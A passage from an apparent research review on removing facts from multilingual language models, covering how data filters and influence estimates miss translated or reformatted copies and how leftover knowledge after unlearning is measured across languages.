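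| Control | Nowhere | Measures lucky guesses |

The first two copies would need to see each fact equally often and in equally varied forms, because both repetition and variety affect recall. The code could not include comments that state the facts, since those would be prose. The researchers should ask the questions twice, before and after training every copy on questions about other people. If the code copy succeeded only after this training, the model would have stored the facts from code but needed the training to state them in prose.

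Existing datasets provide part of the material for a test. The attributes of TOFU's invented authors would be easy to put in a code dictionary. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) contains documents about invented events, written in the style of web pages, along with questions. Using it would require rewriting the documents as code and removing any answers the code still stated in prose.

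Questioning an existing code model would not adequately test whether a model can state in prose a fact it saw only in code. StarCoder2, for example, trained on The Stack v2, which *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) says includes documentation, discussions of software problems and other prose as well as programs. If StarCoder2 correctly named a novelist's birthplace, it could have learned the answer from prose.

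## Which copies of a fact do filters and document tracing miss?

Most tools for finding documents to remove compare words or names, and they are usually built for English prose. They miss translations into other alphabets unless someone adds the foreign spellings. Their success with triples, tables and code depends on small details, such as whether a table lists "Keto Varamidze" or "Varamidze, Keto".

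### Matching exact words

The simplest tool searches for a fixed string, and a related one looks for shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). Both find the usual English sentence about Varamidze's birthplace but miss the other forms.

Developers use n-gram matching to keep benchmarks, the standard tests for models, out of training data. A model trained on the test questions can score high without the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem called contamination. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that n-gram matching often misses test questions merely reworded in English.

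In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the test questions and answers of three multiple-choice benchmarks into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They trained separate versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on each translation, repeating it 36 times, and then gave each one the original English test.

| Model and benchmark | No added training | Trained on a translation (lowest to highest) | Trained on the English test |
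|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 65.3% (German) to 80.6% (Spanish) | 98.0% |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60.1% | 62.0% (Korean) to 77.5% (Spanish) | 97.9% |
| Llama3, MathQA (mathematics) | 42.0% | 81.7% (Korean) to 95.1% (French) | 97.8% |
| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39.0% | 77.0% (Japanese) to 90.4% (French) | 95.6% |
| Llama3, ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 60.8% | 46.2% (Korean) to 79.9% (Italian) | 91.6% |
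| Qwen1.5, ARC-Challenge | 64.2% | 52.6% (Korean) to 84.0% (Chinese) | 97.0% |

Every translation raised the English scores on MMLU and MathQA. On ARC-Challenge, seven of the 14 copies improved and seven got worse. Yao and colleagues think poor translations may be the reason.

Yao and colleagues then tried three existing tests for contamination, all of which examine the model instead of its training data. One gives the model a question and checks how much of the original wording of the answer options it reproduces. Llama3 reproduced 73% of the n-grams after training on the English MMLU test and 10% without any added training. Copies trained on translations of MMLU reproduced only 2% to 5%, so they looked cleaner than the untouched model. Another test flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, no more than chance would produce, and the third couldn't reliably distinguish contaminated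 models from clean ones. The researchers did not search the training text, but an English n-gram search would find little in a Korean translation apart from numbers and a few names.

The gains overstate how well facts pass between languages. Most MathQA answers are numbers, which look the same in all these languages. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This made MMLU easier for the untouched Llama3, raising its score to 90%, but the score of the copy trained on French fell from 79% to 36%. That copy had apparently learned to recognize correct answers without firmly connecting them to their questions.

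Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found a similar effect with Arabic, which has a different alphabet from English. They fine-tuned four models on English practice questions plus varying amounts of the MMLU test in Arabic, up to all of it. English accuracy rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral-7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. A detection method that looks for unusually confident predictions did no better than chance. However, some of the accuracy gain may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the study didn't train a comparison model on unrelated Arabic questions.

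### Matching the names in a fact

A co-occurrence search looks for text that contains both the subject and the object, whatever the words between them. It would find the readable triple, the Python dictionary and the Spanish sentence "Keto Varamidze nació en Kutaisi". It would miss a Wikidata entry that contains only codes, as well as the Russian sentence unless the developer added the Cyrillic spellings.

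Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested how thoroughly this kind of search removes facts. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and code, removed 500 facts in different ways from about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, and then trained the model on that text. To find the facts, they listed alternative spellings and synonyms for each name. For Einstein's field of work, for example, they searched for ten pairs, combining two Persian forms of "Einstein" with five of "physics".

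The model then had to choose the correct object in Persian from five plausible candidates. When the object was a capital, the wrong candidates included the country's largest city apart from the capital and the capitals of its neighbours.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences that named none of the subjects or objects | 7.8% | 47.2% |
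| Without sentences that named both the subject and the object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that named the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No Persian training | Not applicable | 26.0% |

Removing the sentences that named both a fact's subject and its answer took away only about a third of the improvement from Persian training. Some of the remainder came from English, but even among facts the model got wrong in English, it answered 30.1% correctly in Persian, compared with 24.4% when the researchers removed every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had combined neighbouring sentences. A biography may name Varamidze in one sentence and continue "She was born in Kutaisi" in the next, so a filter that looks for both names in one sentence would remove neither.

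Removing every sentence that mentions the subject closes this gap but deletes about 14 times as much text. It also removes all the other information about that person in those sentences, which may suit a privacy request but not a request to remove a single fact.

### Keyword lists and trained classifiers

Hazardous knowledge consists of many related facts, so developers filter for a subject instead of individual pairs of names. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 terms. On test documents from their biology benchmark, the list flagged 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

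The 98% figure doesn't cover Russian documents or database dumps. The test documents were mostly scientific papers, like those that supplied the list's terms. In a second test, the researchers added ordinary web pages, but they chose them from pages the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't detect any that the list had missed.

Other languages could have had little effect on the result, because the main training collection, DCLM, contains English web pages. The final phase of training added papers, Wikipedia, instructions and Stack Exchange questions, but no dedicated collection of code. The filter's success therefore shows that removing English documents works when nearly all the documents are in English. The same list would catch some papers in other languages, because scientists writing in Russian, for example, also use Latin species names such as *Ixodes ricinus*, a tick on the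 list. It would miss a Russian text that translated or transliterated all its terms.

A trained classifier can recognize a subject without relying on particular words, but it depends on its training examples. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on papers would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of documents, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites covered more kinds of prose, but not triples, tables or program code.

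Evidence on other languages comes from classifiers that screen users' requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on English missed harmful requests far more often after they were translated. Adding translations of only the harmful requests to the training data made the classifier flag harmless text instead. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" because it had learned to treat the script itself as a warning sign. Adding translations of harmless examples corrected this. A filter for training documents could easily develop the same two faults.

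Some developers filter training data in several languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes classifiers for toxic text in nine languages, including Chinese and Polish but not Russian or Arabic. The developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. They also used patterns to find and replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. An email address has the same pattern in a Russian page, a table or a Python dictionary, so this method should work in all of them. It would not find a birthplace, which has no such pattern.

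A classifier can also work from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Multilingual embeddings are designed so that a sentence and its translation have similar numbers. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses them to extend English filters for low-quality text to other languages. Developers could extend a filter for hazardous subjects in the same way, but noticing one fact in a page is a different task from judging the page's quality.

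### How many copies each filter leaves

Suppose 1,000 documents in a training collection give Varamidze's birthplace in the forms listed below. The numbers are invented. The first search looks for "Keto Varamidze was born in". The second looks for "Keto Varamidze" and "Kutaisi" in the same sentence or line, and the third for "Varamidze" and "Kutaisi" anywhere in a document. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the English prose and nothing else.

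| Form of the fact | Before filtering | After exact phrase search | After search for both names in a sentence | After search for two keywords in a document | After English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, usual wording | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| English, other wording in one sentence | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| English, names in separate sentences | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Spanish sentence | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
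| Russian sentence | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Triple with readable names | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Triple with codes only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Table row with "Varamidze, Keto" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Python dictionary | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **600** | **355** | **285** | **460** |

The crude keyword search leaves the fewest copies. It finds more of the copies in triples, tables and code than the classifier does, because names stay the same when the format changes. But it would also delete documents that mention Varamidze and Kutaisi for other reasons, such as a report of a reading she gave there. Even a perfect classifier for English prose would leave 400 copies.

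With the Cyrillic spellings added, the keyword search would miss only the five coded triples. A real collection would probably also contain Georgian, Arabic and Chinese pages, each with its own spellings. The developer would have to think of every spelling, including variants that different translators use.

The number of remaining documents poorly predicts what the model will remember. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo recalled facts better when more documents contained both names, but a document in another language may help much less. The 280 Russian documents would help with an English question about as much as five English ones, at the rate Gaber and colleagues measured in small models trained on English and Russian. The 25 readable triples might help more, since models can learn from triples and these keep the English spellings.

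### Searching by meaning or by influence

Embedding search ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to that of a query, such as the sentence about Varamidze's birthplace. With multilingual embeddings, it could find the Russian sentence without a list of spellings. It can also return false matches, because a sentence about another novelist's birthplace in Georgia may have a similar embedding. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* reports many such matches and proposes having a language model check each result. That check can't recover documents the search missed. No published test appears to cover triples or dictionary entries.

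Influence estimates, such as TrackStar, rank documents by their effect on the model's answer, so in principle the language and format don't matter. A common estimate for a training text $u$ and a question $o$ is:

$$\text{influence} \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_o \mid x_o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Each gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, gives the changes to the weights that would make the next piece of text, $y$, more likely after $x$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of a training step. The estimate is large when training on the text would change the weights in a direction that also helps answer the question.

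*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a more elaborate version of this estimate to test influence across languages. For models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights, the researchers found the ten English training passages with the most influence on each of two English prompts. One prompt was a simple factual statement about water, and the other was a conversation about shutting down an AI assistant. They then translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages again.

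The English passages had almost no influence on the translated prompts in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size. This suggests that larger models share more between languages, and that influence estimates can detect this sharing. But the test used only two prompts and began with English passages, so it doesn't show whether a search starting from an English question would find a Korean document.

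The researchers saw a similar change with code. For a Python program that searches a sorted list, one of the most influential texts in the largest model was a Java program for the same task. In the smallest model, one of the most influential texts repeated the letters used as variable names. Neither example involves a fact passing from code to prose.

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such estimates can find translations. They translated 40 medical and biological questions and 50 school mathematics problems into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. For each English original, they ranked all the translations from the same subject and counted how many of the top four were translations of that original.

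They also proposed an estimate with two parts. The direct part is large mainly when the two texts lead the model to predict the same tokens, so it contributes little between "Kutaisi" and "Кутаиси". The indirect part uses the model's final matrix, which turns hidden states into token probabilities and can connect different tokens with related meanings. The table gives the share of the top four that were correct for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.2-3B, in that order.

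| Ranking method | Medicine and biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3%, 3%, 3% | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Similarity of the model's own embeddings | 13%, 13%, 48% | 9%, 15%, 37% |
| HyperINF, the best of the earlier influence methods tested | 69%, 36%, 61% | 37%, 45%, 65% |
| New estimate, direct part only | 49%, 45%, 51% | 45%, 69%, 83% |
| New estimate, both parts | 63%, 53%, 63% | 60%, 75%, 93% |

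Influence methods can therefore find many translations that share few words with the original. The medical results are probably a better guide to facts than the mathematics results, because a mathematics problem keeps its numbers in every language. The poor results for embeddings may not apply to embedding models built for search, since Ren and colleagues used the averaged hidden states of the language models themselves.

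Finding a translation in a training collection would be much harder. Ren and colleagues ranked at most 200 texts at a time, all of them translations, so no English documents competed for the top places. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older influence method, with a measure that equals 1 if a correct sentence always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each search included 300 wrong sentences, but only 0.001 when it covered 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar worked much better at that scale, but they tested it only in English.

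Calculating influence for every document takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes first select candidates by shared words, which discards most translations before the calculation begins. Influence also depends on word order. For the statement that the first US president was George Washington, the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. A search based on "Keto Varamidze was born in Kutaisi" might therefore give a low rank to a list that names each city before the novelists born there, even though that list could help the model answer "Which novelist was born in Kutaisi?"

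### Removing a fact from one language and retraining

Nobody appears to have removed only the English statements of chosen facts from a multilingual collection, retrained a model and tested whether it could still recall those facts in English. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that was almost entirely English, so their results could not show what effect copies in other languages would have.

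*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a more drastic removal, in which researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on many languages but no English. The models became better at predicting English text as the share of widely used languages increased. This could come from shared names, borrowed words or stray English phrases, and the researchers did not test the models on particular facts.

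The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues comes closest, but it ran in the opposite direction. They removed facts from the Persian training text, left them in English and asked about them in Persian. When they removed every Persian mention of the subjects, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't know in English. The model without Persian training scored 27.5% and 24.1%. The larger gap after Persian training is evidence that some facts passed from English to Persian, although most did not.

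The facts that passed were mainly about subjects that appeared often in the English data. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model scored close to the untrained model. Of the facts the model answered correctly in English, it also answered 41.5% correctly in Persian when the subject was internationally famous, but only 25% when the subject came from the Persian-speaking world. The typical Persian subject had 284 mentions in the English data, compared with 196,000 for the typical famous subject.

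If the same pattern holds in the other direction, a fact with thousands of Russian documents is much more likely than one with 280 to survive the removal of its English copies. The result could also differ because English usually dominates the training data and most multilingual models learn their languages together instead of one after another.

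## How is leftover knowledge measured?

After unlearning, a developer has to find out how much of a fact the model can still produce. The result depends on the language and wording of the question and on the choice of score. Two common scores can rank the same two unlearned models in opposite orders.

### Residual access

Skow and colleagues calculate residual access from the average probability of the correct answer on one route, such as a Russian question with an English answer:

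$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p_{FT}$ is the probability before unlearning, $p_U$ is the probability afterwards, and $p_O$ is the retain-only model's probability. If these are 0.85, 0.25 and 0.05, then $R = 0.20/0.80 = 0.25$, so the model has kept a quarter of the probability it gained by learning the facts.

If $p_U$ fell to 0.01, $R$ would be -0.05. The unlearned model would give the correct answer a lower probability than the retain-only model, which was never trained on it. A negative $R$ is no better than $R = 0$, because the goal is to match the retain-only model. The unlearned model may have learned to avoid that answer, or it may no longer write sensible answers.

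Negative values can also offset leaks in an average. When Skow and colleagues used gradient difference to unlearn facts in one language, the average $R$ in other languages was about -0.1, but the models kept an average of 26% of their access in the language where the most access remained.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Comparing removal methods by their Russian scores alone can reveal little about how forgetting spreads across languages. A method that barely changes a model will leave most facts intact in both Russian and English, while one that reduces the model to gibberish will remove them in every language.

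Skow and colleagues therefore stop each method after the same amount of forgetting in its source languages, the ones in which it receives forget examples. They save the model at short intervals and calculate its progress in each source language, where $p_t$ is the current probability of the correct answers:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{p_{FT} - p_t}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

They use the first saved model whose progress averages at least 95% across the source languages and is at least 90% in each one. With the figures above, 95% progress means that the probability has fallen from 0.85 to 0.09. The second condition prevents high progress in one language from making up for low progress in another. For example, a model with progress of 104% in English and 88% in Russian would average 96%, but it would fail because the Russian figure is below 90%.

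*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 12 languages, compares removal methods after tuning each one so that the model still assigns 90% of the original probability to the facts it should keep. This shows how much each method can remove for a similar loss of other knowledge.

This approach is less useful for studying how forgetting spreads, because some methods then cause very little forgetting anywhere. In one test, gradient ascent lowered the average probability of the unwanted answers from 100% to 87%. The model still answered every question about them correctly in the languages used for unlearning, so there was hardly any forgetting that could have spread to other languages.

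### What each score counts

Many studies compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Suppose the question is "Where was Keto Varamidze born?" and the reference is "Keto Varamidze was born in Kutaisi". The table shows how five possible answers would score on three types of measure. Word overlap is the share of the reference's words that the answer repeats in the same order, as in the widely used ROUGE-L score.

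| Model's answer | Exact match | Word overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keto Varamidze was born in Kutaisi. | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Kutaisi is where Keto Varamidze was born. | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Кето Варамидзе родилась в Кутаиси. | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Keto Varamidze was born in Batumi. | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| I don't know. | 0 | 0.00 | No |

Exact match can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Word overlap can score an answer that names the wrong city above a correct but reworded one. To compare meanings, Xiang and colleagues use natural language inference to check whether the answer and the reference imply each other. Other researchers ask a general-purpose language model whether the two match.

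The answer probability in the formula for $R$ is more sensitive, because it can fall before the model's actual answer changes. But it depends on the reference wording, including words that the model can copy from the question. If each word were one token, and the model gave a probability of 0.99 to each of the first five words and 0.01 to "Kutaisi", the average per token would be:

$$(0.99^5 \times 0.01)^{1/6} \approx 0.46$$

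This looks like partial knowledge, although the model has all but lost the city. Subtracting $p_O$ corrects for some of this.

Extraction strength avoids this problem. It measures the largest share of the answer, counted back from the end, that the model can complete word for word when given everything before it. The model in the example would score 0 because it can't supply the last word. A model that could continue "Keto Varamidze was" with "born in Kutaisi" would score 0.5.

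In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores on models when they already knew which facts each had learned. Thirty models had learned 400 TOFU facts in various forms, and another 30 had trained on similar data without those facts. ROUGE distinguished the two groups with a value of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also checked whether each score stayed reliable after further training or rounding the weights to save memory. They found extraction strength and exact memorization most reliable. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the earlier ones.

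That ranking may not apply to other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a model that processes images as well as text, and there BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall.

Skow and colleagues also have a language model grade freely written answers. The grader divides the correct answer into separate facts and marks each as fully disclosed, partly disclosed or absent. It flags gibberish and answers in the wrong language separately, so a correct answer in the wrong language still counts as a leak. On 192 facts, its grades matched those of one human 82% of the time. The human found at least some disclosure in 11 percentage points more of the answers, so the automatic grades probably understate leaks.

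### When the scores disagree

Three results from Hwang and colleagues' benchmark show how much the choice of score matters. In each case, the model had to forget facts about two invented people, then answer 160 questions about them in the four languages used for unlearning. LingTea is an unlearning method designed for multilingual models.

| Model | Unlearning languages | Method | Average answer probability | Answers judged correct |
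|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Latin script | LingTea | 45% | 92% |
| Gemma3-12B | Latin script | NPO | 48% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other scripts | LingTea | 43% | 14% |

LingTea made Gemma forget slightly more than NPO did when measured by answer probability, but less when measured by the judged answers. The judged answers differed far more between Gemma and Qwen after LingTea. Gemma still answered nearly everything correctly and Qwen answered very little, even though their answer probabilities were almost the same.

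A correct answer can remain the model's top answer after its probability has halved, as long as no other answer becomes more likely. This may explain Gemma's results. A developer who looked only at probability would have missed that Gemma still gave the facts when asked.

### Answers in the wrong language

Unlearning in English can make a model answer English questions in another language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught Qwen2-7B seven facts about each of 40 invented people in Chinese, English, German, Korean and Russian. They then used English examples to make it forget some of the people. The table gives the share of correct answers after unlearning with gradient difference, first by exact match and then by ChatGPT's judgment.

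| Question language | Facts to forget: exact match | Facts to forget: judged meaning | Facts to keep: exact match | Facts to keep: judged meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese even when questioned in other languages, and those answers were counted as wrong under exact match. Its very low scores outside Chinese, including on the facts it was supposed to keep, are therefore not reliable evidence of forgetting. The figures for the facts it was supposed to forget are rough. They are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the researchers tested only 14 questions per language.

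To detect this language confusion, Hwang and colleagues developed the N-Mix score. A program that identifies languages can be unreliable on a short or mixed answer, so they split each answer into all its overlapping sequences of three, four, five and six words. They then calculate the share of sequences in a language other than that of the question:

$$\text{N-Mix} = 100 \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6} \frac{\text{sequences of length } n \text{ in another language}}{\text{all sequences of length } n}$$

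A score of 0 means the whole answer is in the language of the question, and 100 means none of it is. Qwen2 scored 100 on English, German and Russian questions and 96 on Korean ones. Llama 2, which had been trained on little text in other languages before the experiment, averaged 0.27 after the same treatment. Llama 3.1, taught in a different set of five languages, scored 99 on English questions because it tended to answer in Spanish.

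Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model switches to equivalent words in another language because this reduces the penalty that gradient ascent puts on the English words of an answer. Two further results fit this explanation. Qwen2 showed almost no confusion when it had learned the facts only in English, and unlearning in all five languages lowered its average N-Mix score from 79 to 0.4.

N-Mix shows when a developer can't trust word matching, but not whether the answer is correct. It could also miss a single foreign word. In an example from *μ²-Bench*, a model that had answered an English question with "wolves" preferred the Spanish "lobos" after unlearning, but most short sequences around that word would still look English.

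### Judging a fact across languages

Average scores for each language may not show whether a model has forgotten the same facts in all of them. If a model forgets half of the facts in English and the other half in Russian, its score is 50% in each language, but a user could still recover every fact. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose two scores that track each fact across several languages.

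The Knowledge Separability Score compares facts that a model should forget with facts that it should keep. Each fact $i$ first receives a forgetting score:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} s_{i,\ell}$$

Here $L$ is the set of languages, and $s_{i,\ell}$ is either the probability of the correct answer in language $\ell$ or a binary score, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first version, KSS-ROC, is the chance that a random fact from the forget set has a higher forgetting score than a random fact from the retain set. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

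The second version, KSS-PR, measures whether the most thoroughly forgotten facts are the ones the model was meant to forget. It matters because the forget set is usually small. Hwang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B 3,800 facts in eight languages and unlearned 1% of them, or 38 facts. Pruning, which removes selected parts of the model, reached a KSS-ROC of 0.91 on answer probability. This means that, on average, 9% of the retained facts, or about 340, ranked as more forgotten than a fact from the forget set. Its KSS-PR was only 0.12. NPO scored 0.99 on KSS-ROC and 0.88 on KSS-PR.

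Both versions use only the order of the facts, so they don't measure how much knowledge remains. If a model gave every unwanted answer a probability of 0.80 and every other answer 0.81, it would get a perfect score even though it retained all the unwanted facts. The average in $S_i$ can also hide one language in which the fact is still available.

The Knowledge Persistence Score looks for such languages. It starts with the facts that a model gets wrong in one language, $\ell_1$, and calculates the share that it gets right in another, $\ell_2$:

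$$ps(\ell_1,\ell_2) = \frac{\text{target facts wrong in } \ell_1 \text{ and right in } \ell_2}{\text{target facts wrong in } \ell_1}$$

If a model gets ten unwanted facts wrong in English but gets four of them right in Russian, its persistence score from English to Russian is 0.4. The final score is the average of these scores over the comparison languages.

Hwang and colleagues tested NPO in the eight languages they had used for teaching and unlearning. When they unlearned 3% of the facts, the average persistence score was 0.37. The score was 0.17 when they started from English and 0.44 when they started from Tamil, so a wrong answer in English was a better sign than one in Tamil that the fact was unavailable in the other languages.

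The persistence score can also be misleading. A model that forgets only one of 20 facts, but forgets it in every language, gets a perfect 0, because the score excludes facts that the model still answers correctly in the starting language. A fact that the model never knew in Tamil also counts as forgotten in Tamil. Researchers therefore need to report how many facts the model got wrong in each language, before and after unlearning.

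### μ²-Bench

Hwang and colleagues built *μ²-Bench* to test these ideas in more languages. It contains 20 facts about each of 250 invented people, such as a hobby, a favourite animal or a parent's job, with a question and answer for each fact in 12 languages. Models are trained on the facts for 200 of these people, then put through unlearning to remove 1%, 3% or 5% of those 200. The other 50 never appear in training.

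The benchmark has two settings. In the first, a model learns and unlearns the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the researchers also test it in Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In the second, it learns and unlearns them in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and the extra tests are in English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu. The extra tests show whether the model can still recall the facts in languages it didn't learn them in.

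The benchmark combines answer probability, judged meaning and the separability score. It also includes a privacy test, which measures how easily someone could tell the forgotten people from the 50 unseen ones using the unlearned model, and compares that with a retain-only model. Dorna and colleagues cite a model that passed this test, then failed after someone rounded its weights. The rounding had not taught the model anything, so the knowledge was probably still there when it passed.

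In experiments with Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the languages used for unlearning and in 72 of 84 in the extra languages. The three methods it was compared with were designed for a single language.

The benchmark has two weaknesses as a measure of leftover knowledge. First, some facts are easy to guess, since a favourite season has only four possible answers and a favourite taste only five. The benchmark does not subtract lucky guesses from its figures for answer probability and judged meaning. Second, its retain-only model learned the remaining facts in all eight languages of a setting, while the models under test learned them in four, so it is not quite what those models would have been without the forget set.

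### Other sources of error

Translation errors can make a model look as if it has remembered or forgotten a fact. While building *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues found a Chinese question that asked for a person's "biggest fear of death" when death was the answer. They corrected such errors by translating the text back into English and checking the result, but no native speakers reviewed the translations. Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. The German word *Drachen* means both "kite" and "dragon", so a correct sentence about a toy kite can come back as one about a dragon.

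The spelling of names also affects the result. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues kept people's names in their English spelling in every language so that a model would recognize them. This makes the test more consistent, but it leaves out questions that write a name in another script, such as "Кето Варамидзе".

If a model never knew a fact through a given route, testing that route can't show whether the model forgot it. The copy of Qwen that Xiang and colleagues taught in Russian scored only 5 out of 100 on German questions before unlearning, so unlearning could lower that score by at most five points. $R$ also becomes unstable in such cases. With probabilities of 0.06 before unlearning, 0.07 afterwards and 0.05 for the retain-only model, $R$ would be 2, although the three probabilities are nearly the same.

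In parts of their analysis, Skow and colleagues include a route only if the probability before unlearning is at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 higher than the retain-only model's. When both question and answer were in a language other than the taught one, 36 to 117 of the 173 languages met both thresholds, depending on the model.

Most scores count a refusal as forgetting, even when the model still contains the fact. Measuring extraction strength can help because it supplies the beginning of the correct answer, which makes a refusal less likely. Multiple-choice questions could also reveal knowledge that the model doesn't give when asked directly.

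**General damage** to a model can also look like forgetting. In one of Skow and colleagues' experiments, changing the weight of each source language reduced full disclosures of a fact from 32% to 26% of a Llama model's answers, while gibberish rose from 6% to 18%. The model may have disclosed less partly because it wrote fewer readable answers. Researchers need to test the retain set on every route where they test the forget set, along with abilities unrelated to either.

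### The smallest adequate test

No published standard sets a minimum number of languages and formats to test, but the evidence so far suggests that a developer should test at least four languages and three formats. Suppose a model learned facts about Varamidze and many other people in English and Russian, and the developer has unlearned those facts in English. German, which uses the Latin alphabet, and Korean, which uses a different script, can serve as languages in which the model never learned them.

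| Question language | Answer language | Format | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Ordinary question | 1 |
| English | Russian, German or Korean | Ordinary question | 3 |
| Russian, German or Korean | English | Ordinary question | 3 |
| Russian, German or Korean | Same as the question | Ordinary question | 3 |
| English | English | Reworded request; unfinished database record | 2 |
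| Russian | Russian | Reworded request; unfinished database record | 2 |

The mixed-language tests help show which step of recall unlearning has changed. The reworded request is also necessary because, in an experiment that Dorna and colleagues cite, paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of unlearned models as much as tenfold. The unfinished record, such as `{"name": "Keto Varamidze", "birthplace": "`, checks whether the model can still supply the fact outside a conversation.

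The developer should run all 14 tests on the model before unlearning, the model after unlearning and a retain-only model. Each test should cover facts to forget and facts to keep. For each fact, the developer should record the probability of the answer and grade a freely written answer on its meaning, whatever language it is in. With 100 facts of each kind, each model writes 2,800 answers. The developer should report the highest $R$ as well as the average, because a user needs only one working route to recover a fact.

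## Does unlearning a fact in one language remove it in others?

Unlearning a fact in one language usually removes it only partly in others. When researchers make a model unlearn a fact in English, its answers in other languages often get worse too, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the languages, the model and the unlearning method. The loss also depends on how the model learned the fact. A fact learned directly in Russian survives English unlearning much better than one the model can state in Russian only because it learned it in English.

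### The first experiments

Choi, Min and Choo (2024) were apparently the first to study this question, in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They had BLOOM unlearn a set of English sentences and then tested it on their translations. They measured the share of tokens in a sentence that the model ranked first given the preceding tokens. This share did not fall significantly in the other languages, so they concluded that unlearning in one language does not automatically carry over to others.

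This is weak evidence about facts, because the sentences came from a translation benchmark and BLOOM may never have memorized them. Before unlearning, the larger of two BLOOM models predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English sentences chosen for forgetting and 36.6% in other English sentences from the same benchmark. Much of its score in other languages therefore probably reflected general skill at predicting text, which unlearning should preserve.

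Choi and colleagues also tested unlearning on real facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, in BLOOM and another family of multilingual models, XGLM. They had the models unlearn these facts in nine languages at once, so the results can't show whether forgetting spreads from one language to the others. English was one of the nine, but the smaller XGLM model's accuracy on the English versions fell only from 28% to 25%.

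*Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, posted in 2024 and published in 2025) studied false information in language models. According to the summary in *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), false claims that a model learned in one language could spread to others, and the usual unlearning in English was not enough to stop them. For example, a false claim from a Russian document could turn up in English answers, and removing it only in English might leave it available in Russian. Lu and Koehn attributed the differences between languages mainly to how much training text each one had. Later experiments only partly support this explanation.

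### Taught in one language, unlearned in another

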